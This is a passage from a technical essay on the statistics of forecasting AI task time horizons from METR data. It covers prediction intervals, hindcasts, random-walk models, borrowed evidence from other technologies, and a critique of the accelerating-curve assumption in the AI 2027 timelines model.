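A 95% interval for the slope runs from b − t × SE(b) to b + t × SE(b). The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the scatter from so few points. It is 3.18 here and would be 1.96 with a very large sample. The interval is 0.0039 to 0.0131 doublings a day, or a doubling time of 76 to 257 days. The range of doubling times is asymmetric around the estimate of 118 days because the doubling time is the reciprocal of the slope.

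### The prediction interval

For a future date x₀, the prediction interval is

ŷ₀ ± t × s × √( 1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)² )

Here ŷ₀ is the value on the line at that date and n is the number of systems. The 1 under the root accounts for the scatter of a single new system around the line. The 1/n term reflects uncertainty in the line's height, and the last term reflects uncertainty in its slope and grows as the date moves away from the middle of the data.

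On 31 December 2027, x₀ is 1,040 and the line reaches 14.96, or 529 hours. The terms under the root are 1, 0.2 and 18.8, and the square root of their sum is 4.47. Multiplying by 0.308 and 3.18 gives 4.38 doublings, a factor of 21 in each direction. The 95% interval runs from about 25 hours (three working days) to about 11,000 hours (more than five working years).

Nearly all of that width comes from the slope. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) makes the same point with the AI system o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. With a doubling time of 218 days, horizons would reach one working month (167 hours) 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving every measured horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

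Small errors at the end of the record also produce larger errors in the forecast. METR's January values predate its March correction of the regularisation mistake, and its current value for Claude Opus 4.5 is 293 minutes, 8% below the January value of 320. Using 293 and leaving the other four values unchanged lengthens the doubling time to 124 days and cuts the central forecast by 26%, to 392 hours.

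### Adding one older system

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and METR's January table lists its horizon as 3.5 minutes. Adding this sixth point changes the doubling time to 153 days, with a 95% interval of 129 to 187. The central forecast for the end of 2027 falls to 156 hours, and its 95% interval shrinks to a factor of 3.1 each way, or 50 to 488 hours. The central forecast from the 2025 data, 529 hours, is just above this interval.

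Adding GPT-4 makes the fit slightly worse, with s rising from 0.31 to 0.34. The interval still shrinks because GPT-4 is almost two years older than the other five systems. The longer baseline raises Σ(x − x̄)² from 45,470 to 616,790, which cuts the slope term under the root from 18.8 to 1.8. The multiplier t also falls, from 3.18 to 2.78.

A longer baseline improves the forecast only if growth ran at one rate throughout. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the horizon doubled every 174 days on average, compared with 118 days on the 2025 line. If progress sped up in 2024, the GPT-4 reading mostly reflects an outdated rate, yet the formula still gives it heavy weight in the forecast for 2027. The 2025 data can't show whether progress sped up, because 174 days is well within their interval of 76 to 257 days.

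The forecast also depends heavily on the single old reading, GPT-4's horizon. Doubling that horizon roughly halves the 2027 forecast. On METR's older suite, GPT-4's horizon was 5.4 minutes, and with that value the doubling time is 171 days and the central forecast is 100 hours.

A trend line from 3.5 to 320 minutes also crosses the flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where steady improvement does not necessarily produce steady doublings. This is less worrying because METR's horizons closely match Fithian's ability estimates.

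The choice of systems affects the interval even more than it affects the line. In the table below, one row leaves out Claude Opus 4, which scored below o3 and so never held the record. Another adds the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which METR scored at 3.6 minutes.

| Systems in the fit | Doubling time (95% interval) | Forecast for 31 Dec 2027 | Factor each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five from 2025 | 118 days (76–257) | 529 hours | 21 |
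| The same without Claude Opus 4 | 120 days (66–687) | 494 hours | 91 |
| Five from 2025, plus GPT-4 of March 2023 | 153 days (129–187) | 156 hours | 3.1 |
| Five from 2025, plus both versions of GPT-4 | 138 days (111–181) | 233 hours | 5.8 |

Leaving out Claude Opus 4 hardly moves the line but makes the interval more than four times as wide in each direction, because only two degrees of freedom remain. Adding the later GPT-4 also widens the interval. Its horizon was almost the same as that of the version released eight months earlier, so it lies 0.94 doublings below the line. The factor of 3.1 was therefore partly luck, because the one old system in the fit happened to lie close to a line through the new ones.

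### Where the assumptions fail

The formula relies on four assumptions:

- The trend in log horizon is a straight line, including after the data end.
- Each system's error is independent of the others'.
- The scatter is the same size at every date.
- Nobody chose the systems because of their scores.

The t multiplier also requires roughly bell-shaped residuals, which nobody can check with five points.

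The straight line is the hardest to defend over two years. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four differently shaped curves to METR's data about equally well, but the curves give very different projections. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart in February 2026, was above both lines.

The errors in the five-system example do not look independent. All three Anthropic systems lie below the line and both OpenAI systems lie above it. If the three minus signs and two plus signs were assigned at random, this pattern would occur one time in ten, so it is only weak evidence. But systems from one developer share code, data and training methods, which is a good reason to expect their errors to be correlated.

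Suppose a forecaster gives each developer its own line, with a common slope. The doubling time barely changes, at 116 days, but s drops from 0.31 to 0.08 doublings, and the prediction interval for an Anthropic system at the end of 2027 shrinks from a factor of 21 to a factor of 3. The forecaster has learned nothing new about 2027. The interval shrinks because fitting three parameters to five points leaves almost no scatter, and the formula gives a narrower interval when there is less scatter.

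The trend's interval doesn't account for errors that all the systems share. METR's 95% intervals for the five horizons imply standard errors of about 0.4 to 0.5 doublings each, more than the 0.31 by which the points scatter around the line. Kwa and colleagues note that much of that error is common to all the systems. Shared error doesn't show up as scatter, so the trend's interval applies only to a horizon measured on the same suite, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours. Measuring a horizon of 156 or 529 hours will require other tasks, and changing the suite adds its own error.

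The scatter is probably not constant either. In the January table, the upper limit is 1.7 times the estimate for o3 and 2.3 times for Claude Opus 4.5. Weighting the points by precision made little difference to Kwa and colleagues' trend up to early 2025. It would matter more now, because METR measures the newest systems least precisely and those systems have the most influence on a short trend.

### Record-setting systems

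Most charts of the frontier keep only systems that beat all earlier ones. Dror Poleg's dashboard, for instance, plots the running maximum of METR's horizons across 26 systems. METR's own selection also favours high scorers. For the January release, METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 systems. It left out some because they were far from the frontier when released and so unlikely to change the trend, and others because they were no longer available or needed too much adaptation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons* page says the METR results it shows are not a complete record of the most capable systems, and lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a horizon.

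Choosing the highest readings favours those with upward measurement errors. If five equally capable systems have independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings, the highest of the five readings will be 0.35 doublings too high on average. With two systems, the excess is 0.17. A constant excess would raise the whole line without changing its slope. But if the number of closely matched systems grew from two to five during the nine months of the example, about 0.18 of the 2.3 doublings on the line would come from measurement error, and the true doubling time would be 128 days instead of 118.

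Keeping only record-setting systems also makes the scatter look too small, because a running maximum can never fall and systems that miss the record through bad luck are left out. A forecaster can avoid some of this effect by fixing the inclusion rule before looking at the scores, for example by including every flagship release from a named list of developers. The forecast is then for a typical flagship. A forecast of the record needs a separate allowance for how far the best system tends to exceed the typical one.

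### Release dates

Kwa and colleagues date each system from the day its developer first announced it publicly, but the capability existed earlier inside the company. A constant delay between completion and announcement shifts the trend line sideways without changing its slope. If developers steadily shortened the delay by a total of 30 days over the nine months of the example, the systems were completed over 303 days instead of 273, and the doubling time measured by completion would be 131 days.

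Kwa and colleagues tested several variations on their analysis, including using estimated training dates instead of release dates, and found their long-run results largely robust. A one-month change in the delay between training and release hardly affects a trend fitted over six years, but it does matter for one fitted over nine months.

Fitting only released systems can also hide recent growth. According to Infobae, Anthropic put the company's acceleration at 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR estimated 1.9 because it included systems that Anthropic had not yet released. Each figure is well within the other's uncertainty, but outside forecasters can usually compute only the one based on public releases.

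### METR's doubling times by start date

METR fits the same kind of line to longer records. The fitted doubling time depends strongly on where the record begins, as the table shows. The last column extrapolates from Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute time horizon to 31 December 2027, using each rate from the newer suite.

| Systems released since | Older suite (95% interval) | Newer suite (95% interval) | Horizon at end of 2027 |
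|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 80 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 311 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 2,150 hours |

The forecasts differ by a factor of 27. The two ends of METR's interval for the trend since 2023 give forecasts of 145 and 767 hours, which differ by a factor of about 5. The 2019 and 2024 start dates both give forecasts outside that range, so the start date matters more than the error that METR's interval measures.

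Later start dates give faster growth, as they would if progress had sped up, but shorter windows also give noisier estimates. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their 2024–2025 trend because it was based on only seven frontier systems. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates from newer data that time horizons doubled every four months over 2024–2025 and every three months in 2025 alone. The five-system example gives a doubling time of nearly four months for 2025, with an interval that easily includes both estimates.

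*You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that METR's measurements show a trend over several years but are too noisy to show one over short periods. It gives the example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released 15 months after GPT-4 and is plainly more capable, but whose interval still overlaps substantially with GPT-4's. The overlap exaggerates the problem because the two systems share much of their error. The argument holds better for systems released a few months apart.

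Kwa and colleagues ran into this early on. Nine systems from 2023 and 2024 gave a doubling time of about six months, but the 2024 systems alone gave about three. So they wrote the very short SWAA tasks to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3 and extend the record back to 2019. Errors in single points matter little over such a long record. In METR's note on the limitations of time horizons, one of the paper's main authors says the slope would be much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. The longer record gives a reliable average for 2019–2025, but the precision of that average has no bearing on whether it describes 2027.

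More recent data have not resolved the difference. Poleg's dashboard, which includes observations up to April 2026, lists METR's fitted doubling times as about 188 days over the full record and 129 days since 2023.

### What METR's bootstrap of the trend covers

METR computes the interval for its doubling time with the same hierarchical bootstrap it uses for single horizons, fitting a new line to each redrawn set of horizons. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times and obtained a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. They were more confident in the slope than in any single horizon, because errors that the systems share have little effect on the slope.

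This interval covers the choice of tasks and chance variation between runs, with the AI systems, their dates, the starting year and the straight line held fixed. The regression interval in the worked example is calculated from the systems' scatter around the line, assuming they are a random sample, so it leaves out any error they share. METR's 107 to 161 days and the 111 to 181 days from seven systems therefore measure different errors, though the ranges are similar, and neither includes all the error covered by the other.

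Kwa and colleagues tested the choice of systems separately by resampling the systems. This was one of several perturbations in their sensitivity analysis of when AI systems will reach a one-month horizon. The overall 80% interval for that date was about two years wide, centred on mid-2029. It did not account for future changes in the trend or the difference between test tasks and real work, which they considered responsible for most of their uncertainty. If the 2024–2025 trend continued instead, the probability of reaching a one-month horizon by the end of 2027 was 50%.

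The interval also leaves out uncertainty in the human completion times. ErnestScribbler's check found the doubling time robust, but including this uncertainty widened the intervals around individual horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the completion times as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons, and any forecast made from them, by 2.3.

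METR's change of suite directly tests how much the tasks matter. The doubling time since 2023 fell partly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%. The new figure of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211. But METR points out that the interval describes the variation to expect from an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of theirs, so the shift is larger than the bootstrap would suggest. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which resampling the old tasks could not have revealed.

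## Holding back later data to see how error grows with lead time

In a hindcast, the forecaster makes a projection using only the data available at some past date, then compares it with what followed. This tests how well such forecasts do in practice, which a regression interval cannot do because it comes from the same data as the trend line. Repeating the hindcast from many past dates shows how the error grows with lead time, the time between the last data point used and the date being forecast.

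### The procedure

1. Choose a past date and keep only what a forecaster could have seen by then, including the version of the measurement in use.
2. Fit the model by a rule fixed in advance, such as a straight line through the last five flagship releases.
3. Project the fit to the date of every later measurement.
4. For each one, record the lead time, the error (measured value minus projected value) and whether the prediction interval contained the outcome.
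5. Move the date forward and repeat until the data run out.
6. Group the errors by lead time.

The table shows the results of applying these steps to the five systems from 2025, with Claude Opus 4.6 as an extra outcome. Errors are in doublings, with lead times in brackets.

| Last system in the fit | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | +0.14 (77 days) | −0.30 (186 days) | +0.18 (259 days) |
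| GPT-5 (August 2025) | | −0.51 (109 days) | −0.09 (182 days) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | | | +0.42 (73 days) |

A typical error is about 0.3 doublings, and the errors don't grow with lead time. This is only weak evidence that error stays flat, because the six errors are measured against just three outcomes and the longest lead time is under nine months. The table also breaks the first rule, because it uses values that METR published in January 2026, which nobody had in May 2025.

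### Why random cross-validation is not enough

Cross-validation also hides part of the data, fits the model to the rest and checks its predictions on the hidden part. If the hidden part is a random sample, the model has been fitted to AI systems released shortly before and after most of the hidden ones. The test then measures how well the model interpolates, whereas a forecast has only earlier data to work from. A straight line and a gentle curve can interpolate equally well but give very different predictions for two years after the data end.

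Ho and colleagues checked their conversion from capability scores to time horizons by fitting it to about 60% of the AI systems, chosen at random, and testing it on the other 40%. This supports using the conversion for systems like those in the sample, but it does not test their three-year extrapolation, because the split was not by date. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) cross-validates by holding out families of tasks rather than later data, so it tests whether a success curve predicts the same AI system's results on other tasks.

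### Checking the worked example against Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days after the last system in the worked regression. METR's corrected value for the model's 50% horizon is 719 minutes.

| Fit | Forecast | 95% interval | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five systems from 2025 | 537 min | 189–1,529 min | +0.42 doublings |
| The same plus GPT-4 | 400 min | 185–868 min | +0.84 doublings |

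Both intervals contain the outcome. The short fit assigned about three times as much probability as the long fit to a result near 719 minutes, which is mild evidence for the faster trend. But the two lines were only 0.42 doublings apart on that date. By the end of 2027 they are 1.76 doublings apart, at 529 and 156 hours, so a test at a lead time of 73 days cannot settle which forecast to use at 767 days.

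The comparison also mixes two versions of the measurement. The fitted values come from January, before METR corrected its regularisation mistake on 3 March, and the outcome comes from after the correction. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the value first reported for Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours, or 870 minutes. That figure is the fairer comparison because it has the same flaw as the fitted values, and it is almost equal to the long fit's upper limit of 868 minutes. Using corrected values for both Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) and the outcome gives forecasts of 492 and 388 minutes, and both fits pass again.

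A forecaster working in late December 2025 would have done worse. The published values for the five systems then came from the older task suite, and METR lists them as 56, 94, 86, 138 and 289 minutes. A line through them predicts 418 minutes for Opus 4.6, with an interval of 215 to 814. METR first reported 870 minutes, more than double the prediction. The change of suite accounts for part of this error, since a line through the same five systems' values on the new suite predicts 537 minutes.

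The error in a forecast of METR's next published number has to include changes of suite, but the error in a forecast of progress on a fixed set of tasks should leave them out. The second kind of forecast has to be checked against results on the old tasks, and METR's old series stops in November 2025. The list of systems also needs to be frozen. A December forecaster would also have had GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are missing from the five only because METR did not re-estimate them in January.

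### Six forecasting methods compared

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) used hindcasts on 38 AI systems to choose between six ways of predicting benchmark scores. Two methods predict the score directly, from either the release date or the logarithm of training computation. The other four first predict a general measure of capability and then convert it into a benchmark score.

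One of these measures, PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures most of the variation between systems. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two systems' answers. In the two-step methods, a straight line relates date or computation to capability, and an S-shaped curve relates capability to the score. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the line only to frontier systems, those that no earlier system had beaten, but the curve to all the systems.

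The systems were sorted by release date into four groups of roughly equal size. Each method was fitted to the first group and tested on the second, then fitted to the first two and tested on the third, and so on. The table gives the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) for frontier systems across six benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | From training computation | From release date |
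|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Computation through Elo did worst of all, so an intermediate step does not always help. Release date did better than computation in both two-step routes, perhaps because it also reflects improvements in algorithms. With so few frontier systems, the gap between 8.2 and 9.5 could easily be due to chance. Pimpale and colleagues chose the route through Elo for their forecasts because nearly every public frontier system has an Elo rating.

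Some of their test periods lasted only two months, and they acknowledge that this leaves little evidence about longer lead times. Their data also include only one Elo rating per system. If those ratings date from the end of the period, the early fits used comparisons with systems that did not exist yet.

They made two kinds of forecast for January 2026, about eleven months ahead. The low forecast assumes a simple agent with basic tools, and the high forecast assumes the best publicly known setup. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, the low forecast was 54% and the high forecast was 87%. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, they were 55% and 66%. For RE-Bench they made only one forecast, a score of 0.73, where 1 matches human experts.

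Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, six points below the high forecast. That is within the error the hindcast suggested, but percentage points understate misses near the ceiling. On the S-curve, this miss is equivalent to forecasting 61% and observing 50%. The curve also assumes that a perfect score is possible, so faulty tasks would make it overshoot near the top. Testing the low forecast would require running newer systems in the original simple agent.

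The RE-Bench forecast may have been too low. Opus 4.6 passed most or all of its runs on four of the five tasks, but pass rates do not convert into the score that Pimpale and colleagues predicted. They had warned that their method ignored the new reasoning systems and might be too cautious. Despite that warning, the high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too optimistic.

### Errors pooled across 53 technologies

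AI has too short a record to show how forecasts do many years out, but other technologies have longer ones. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran hindcasts on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer. They compared two models of the logarithm of cost, y. The first is a fixed line with scatter:

y_t = y₀ + μt + e_t

Here μ is the yearly rate of change, and the error e_t affects only year t. The second model is a random walk with drift:

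y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

Each year's value starts from where the previous year's ended, so a shock n_t shifts every later value. Farmer and Lafond preferred this model, partly because it forecast better on average, especially at short lead times.

To forecast τ years ahead, they took the latest value and added τ times the average of the last m yearly changes. The error has two parts:

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (the sum of the next τ shocks)

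where μ̂ is the estimated drift. If each shock has variance K², the shocks add up to a variance of τK². Averaging m changes leaves a variance of K²/m in the drift, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies that by τ². The total is

variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Shocks cause most of the forecast error until the lead time exceeds the length of the sample, after which uncertainty about the drift causes more. A very long sample makes the drift error negligible but doesn't reduce the error from shocks, so more history can never make a random walk fully predictable.

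Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the estimated K and by √(τ + τ²/m), which put errors from all technologies and lead times on one scale so that they could be pooled. They based each forecast on only the last five yearly changes and started from every possible year, which gave them 6,391 forecasts with lead times of up to 20 years.

Many of these forecasts overlap, so their errors are not independent. To account for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of data sets from the model, ran the same hindcasts on them, and checked whether the real errors fell within the simulated range.

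The errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond accounted for the difference by assuming that consecutive shocks are positively correlated, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They chose the strength of the correlation, 0.63, to match the errors. Averaging the estimates from individual technologies gave only about 0.25, which was inconsistent with the pooled errors. The match is therefore less impressive than a prediction made in advance, though one adjustable number fits all 20 lead times.

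### What carries over to AI

The case for borrowing these results is that they come from genuine forecasts across very different industries. The pooled errors include the effects of sudden changes in trend, which a regression interval leaves out. Error still grew with lead time when Farmer and Lafond discarded a random half of the technologies.

The size of the errors is harder to estimate from other technologies. Faster technologies had larger shocks, but AI improved much faster than any technology in the data. DNA sequencing, the fastest of the 53, became cheaper by a factor of 2.3 a year, while the time horizons of the five systems grew by a factor of about 9. Farmer and Lafond fitted two formulas relating shock size to speed. At AI's speed, one gives a typical yearly shock of 2.5 doublings and the other gives 1.3, so they produce very different intervals.

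Their selection of technologies probably also makes forecasting look easier than it was. They started with 66 and dropped 13, including nuclear power, that showed no statistically significant improvement over the full record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which trends would fail. Cost in dollars is also a steadier unit than a time horizon, which can change when someone adds tasks to a suite.

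For their technologies, forecasts improved with longer samples, up to the 16 years they tested, as expected if the rate of progress stays constant. AI progress may be less steady, since growth appears to have sped up in 2024 and *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts it will slow again in 2026 or 2027. If the rate changes that often, old data can make a forecast worse.

Forecasting from a variable other than time may not reduce error much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared time trends with Wright's law, under which costs fall as cumulative production grows. In most cases the two forecasts missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. If the same is true of AI forecasts, agreement between a time trend and a compute-based model is weak evidence that either is right.

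The formula for how error grows is therefore worth borrowing, but K has to come from AI data.

### The five systems as a random walk

AI systems appear at irregular intervals, so let the variance of the shocks grow with the number of days between releases. The drift uses only the first and last systems:

μ̂ = (8.32 − 5.91) / 273 = 0.00885 doublings a day

This is a doubling time of 113 days. The shock size comes from how far each change in log horizon, Δy, departs from the drift over the Δx days between two releases:

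K² = (1/3) × Σ (Δy − μ̂Δx)² / Δx = 0.0063

The divisor is three because there are four changes and one estimated drift. K is thus 0.0794 doublings for one day, or about 1.5 for a year, since it grows with the square root of time. The end of 2027 is 767 days after the last system, and the record covers 273 days, so the 95% interval extends

3.18 × 0.0794 × √(767 + 767²/273) = 13.7 doublings

in each direction from a central forecast of 588 hours. It runs from under three minutes to more than seven million hours, which is no forecast at all. Adding GPT-4 helps, but the random walk still gives a far wider interval than the fixed line.

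| Record | Fixed line, end of 2027 | Random walk, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Five systems from 2025 | 529 hours, ±4.4 doublings | 588 hours, ±13.7 doublings |
| The same plus GPT-4 | 156 hours, ±1.6 doublings | 179 hours, ±7.4 doublings |

The central forecasts are similar because both models project a steady rate, but the intervals differ because scatter has a different meaning in each model. Under the fixed line, a reading above the trend is measurement error or a one-off feature of that system, with no effect on later systems. Under the random walk, it is process noise, a real gain that all later systems inherit. If the true rate and size of the scatter were known, the fixed line's interval would be 0.6 doublings each way at any date, while the random walk's would still reach 4.3 by the end of 2027.

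Much of the scatter appears to be measurement error. METR's intervals for the five horizons are wide enough to account for all of it, even if the systems share part of the error. Measurement error also tends to make large and small changes alternate, because a reading that is too high makes the change before it look too large and the change after it too small. The four changes between the five systems do alternate, with the first and third above the average rate and the second and fourth below it. However, Anthropic and OpenAI releases alternate in the same order, so a lasting difference between the two companies' systems would produce the same pattern.

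A fixed line cannot fully describe capability growth, because a better training method carries over to later systems. For these five systems, a realistic interval is probably wider than 4.4 doublings but much closer to 4.4 than to 13.7. Testing an AI system several times on fresh sets of comparable tasks would narrow this estimate, because the system stays the same and any differences between its results must be measurement error.

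## Rival models that fit the same record

The fixed line and the random walk treat scatter differently, but both assume a steady average rate of progress. If the rate is changing, both have structural error, and a handful of residuals won't show how much that error matters. A forecaster can get a rough idea by fitting several defensible models, dropping any that fit clearly worse, and comparing the projections of the rest. The gap between those projections can still understate the structural error, because the true trend may not match any of the models.

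### Three curves through five systems

Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes T days and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

t = T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If r is 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and if r is 1.1, each takes 10% more. As r approaches 1, the curve becomes the straight line of the worked example. For any fixed r, the forecaster fits only T and the starting level, so all three curves are equally flexible. Least squares gives these results for the five systems from 2025:

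| Each new doubling takes | First doubling | Residual standard deviation | Forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 | Forecast for 31 Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 109 days | 0.29 doublings | 504 min | 147 hours |
| The same time | 118 days | 0.31 doublings | 537 min | 529 hours |
| 10% less time | 128 days | 0.33 doublings | 580 min | 78,000 hours |

The forecasts for February 2026 differ by 0.2 doublings, less than the scatter around any of the curves. By the end of 2027 they differ by nine doublings, a factor of more than 500. The highest forecast, 39 working years, is far above the straight line's 95% interval, whose upper limit is about 11,000 hours. The slowing curve fits best, but the accelerating curve's forecast was closest to the measured horizon of Opus 4.6, which was 719 minutes.

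### Four trajectories through METR's task results

In February 2026, Jonas Moss made a larger comparison using METR's individual task results. Moss used a Bayesian model, of a kind common in educational testing, that gives every AI system an ability and every task a difficulty. Abilities vary at random around a curve that depends on release date. Moss tried four curves: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. The straight line means exponential growth in the time horizon, while the quadratic and the power law, once fitted, both gave faster than exponential growth.

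Moss compared the four models with leave-one-out scores, which sum the log probabilities a model gives to results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about 6 points, a small gap for a sum over thousands of results, and all four models had a Brier score of 0.067. But the levelling-off curve almost never reaches a 50% horizon of one month, while an equal mix of the quadratic and the power law reaches an 80% horizon of 125 years around April 2031 on average.

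The close scores are weak evidence that the trajectories are equally good. The observations in Moss's model are results on tasks, so leaving one out removes a single result rather than a whole AI system. If one of GPT-5's results is missing, its results on other tasks still give a good estimate of its ability, so the prediction of the missing result hardly depends on the curve fitted through the systems' abilities. Testing the curve requires removing whole AI systems, and testing a forecast requires removing every system released after some date. That leaves a few dozen observations at most, so even the right test might not distinguish between the trajectories.

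Thomas Kwa of METR objected that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly faster-than-exponential power law would fit the whole period best. Moss refitted all four curves to the combined data from METR's older and newer suites, and their scores were within about 3 points of each other. This doesn't refute Kwa, because the score is so insensitive that the results would be close whether or not he was right. Moss also saw a kink in the longer record that a single smooth curve fits poorly, but did not test a line with a bend. Ho and colleagues place a bend at April 2024, which gives some support to that model.

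### How the AI 2027 model reaches infinity

The best-known forecast with an accelerating curve is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. The forecast estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do all the coding that the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.

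Their simpler method extends METR's trend. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability and draws the other quantities at random from ranges chosen by each forecaster. The first doubling takes a median of 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. Lifland gave 45% probability to doublings of constant length, 45% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, and 10% to each taking 10% more. He thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 10 years on METR's tasks, while Jurkovic's figure was six weeks. The simulation then allows for cost, speed, unreleased AI systems and the help researchers get from AI.

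When r is 0.9, rⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total time for any number of doublings stays below T/(1 − r). If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, that limit is 45 months. With March 2025 as the starting point, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. The next table gives the months needed to reach each threshold before the other adjustments, assuming 2,000 hours in a working year.

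| Each new doubling takes | 250 hours (Jurkovic) | 20,000 hours (Lifland) | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| The same time | 45 | 73 | Never |
| 10% longer | 71 | 168 | Never |

The two thresholds differ by a factor of 80, but on the accelerating curve they are only eight months apart, compared with more than two years at a constant rate. Choosing the accelerating curve therefore makes the required horizon seem almost unimportant, even though nobody knows what it is.

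### titotal's critique and the replies

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the *AI 2027* timelines model. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Its fullest answer is *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, parts of which Lifland wrote in the first person.

titotal first attacked the premise that later doublings get easier. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that moving from one-month to two-month tasks takes less new skill than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this for AI systems, which learn from examples, because long projects supply fewer of them. Lifland agreed that the original argument was underdeveloped but now thought the accelerating curve deserved more than 45%. He reasons that short tasks depend mostly on specialised knowledge, while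 long ones depend on planning and correcting mistakes, which carry over from one project to another.

Lifland also estimated how hard various doublings would be, and then calculated what his answers implied for r. He got an r of 0.93 when comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks, and 0.7 when comparing weeks with years. A curve with a single r can't match both, so by Lifland's estimates the model has the wrong shape. The project kept the model because it found no better curve that was equally simple.

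A second dispute is whether a time horizon can be infinite. titotal found the idea unreasonable, since even a system with a thousand-year horizon would be extremely powerful. The project replied that the horizon is relative to people, so a system that succeeds at least 80% of the time on human tasks of every length has an infinite 80% horizon.

A toy model discussed on the AI Futures Project's blog shows how this could happen. Suppose a person's performance after time t is h₀ + h × t and an AI system's is a₀ + a × t. The system starts ahead but gains more slowly, so the person catches up at

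t = (a₀ − h₀) / (h − a)

As a rises towards h, this time grows without limit, even though the system's skill stays finite. A reader objected that extra time brings diminishing returns, which would make the straight lines wrong. The reader added that chess engines surpassed people without solving infinitely long puzzles.

Even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, that doesn't mean each doubling has been 10% faster than the last since the horizon was 15 minutes. Growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite. The project accepts that this is conceivable but thinks an earlier acceleration is more likely. It also regards the recent speed-up in METR's data as weak evidence for its curve, so the choice between the two models depends mostly on the conceptual arguments.

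The date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on T and r, so it stays the same if the starting horizon is 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. titotal took this as a sign that something was wrong with the model. The project answered that the ease of doubling should depend on capability, so a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling. Under that rule, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years. This removes the absurd result but makes the forecast depend heavily on the present doubling time, which METR's data determine poorly.

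titotal also ran the model backwards. Its formula for AI's help to researchers implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated a speed-up of 3–30%. The cause was a coding mistake. Lifland had meant to interpolate the speed-up minus one, but the program interpolated the whole factor. Halfway from today's factor of 1.1 to a superhuman coder's 8.5, the program used 3.06 instead of 1.87. Fixing this alone moved the median nine months later. It also made the accelerating curve match past time horizons much better, which the project credits largely to luck because nobody had run that check before publication.

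Another complaint was that the model had too many parameters for METR's 11 data points. titotal fitted two accelerating curves with three parameters each, and both matched the record closely. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. The project agreed that many curves fit, but argued that leaving out research automation would only move the guesswork into an adjustment outside the model. That is a fair reason to include it, but adding a parameter without data to estimate it does not make the forecast better supported.

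The second *AI 2027* method had a similar problem. It began with a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, and Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a ceiling of about 2. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the curve was already close to it. The simulation didn't use the fitted dates, because each forecaster entered their own. The *AI 2027* team said the fit had informed those dates and made this clearer in the write-up.

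Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder under the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029 because of fixes to problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, along with a few smaller changes. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

### Revisions from new data and from new structure

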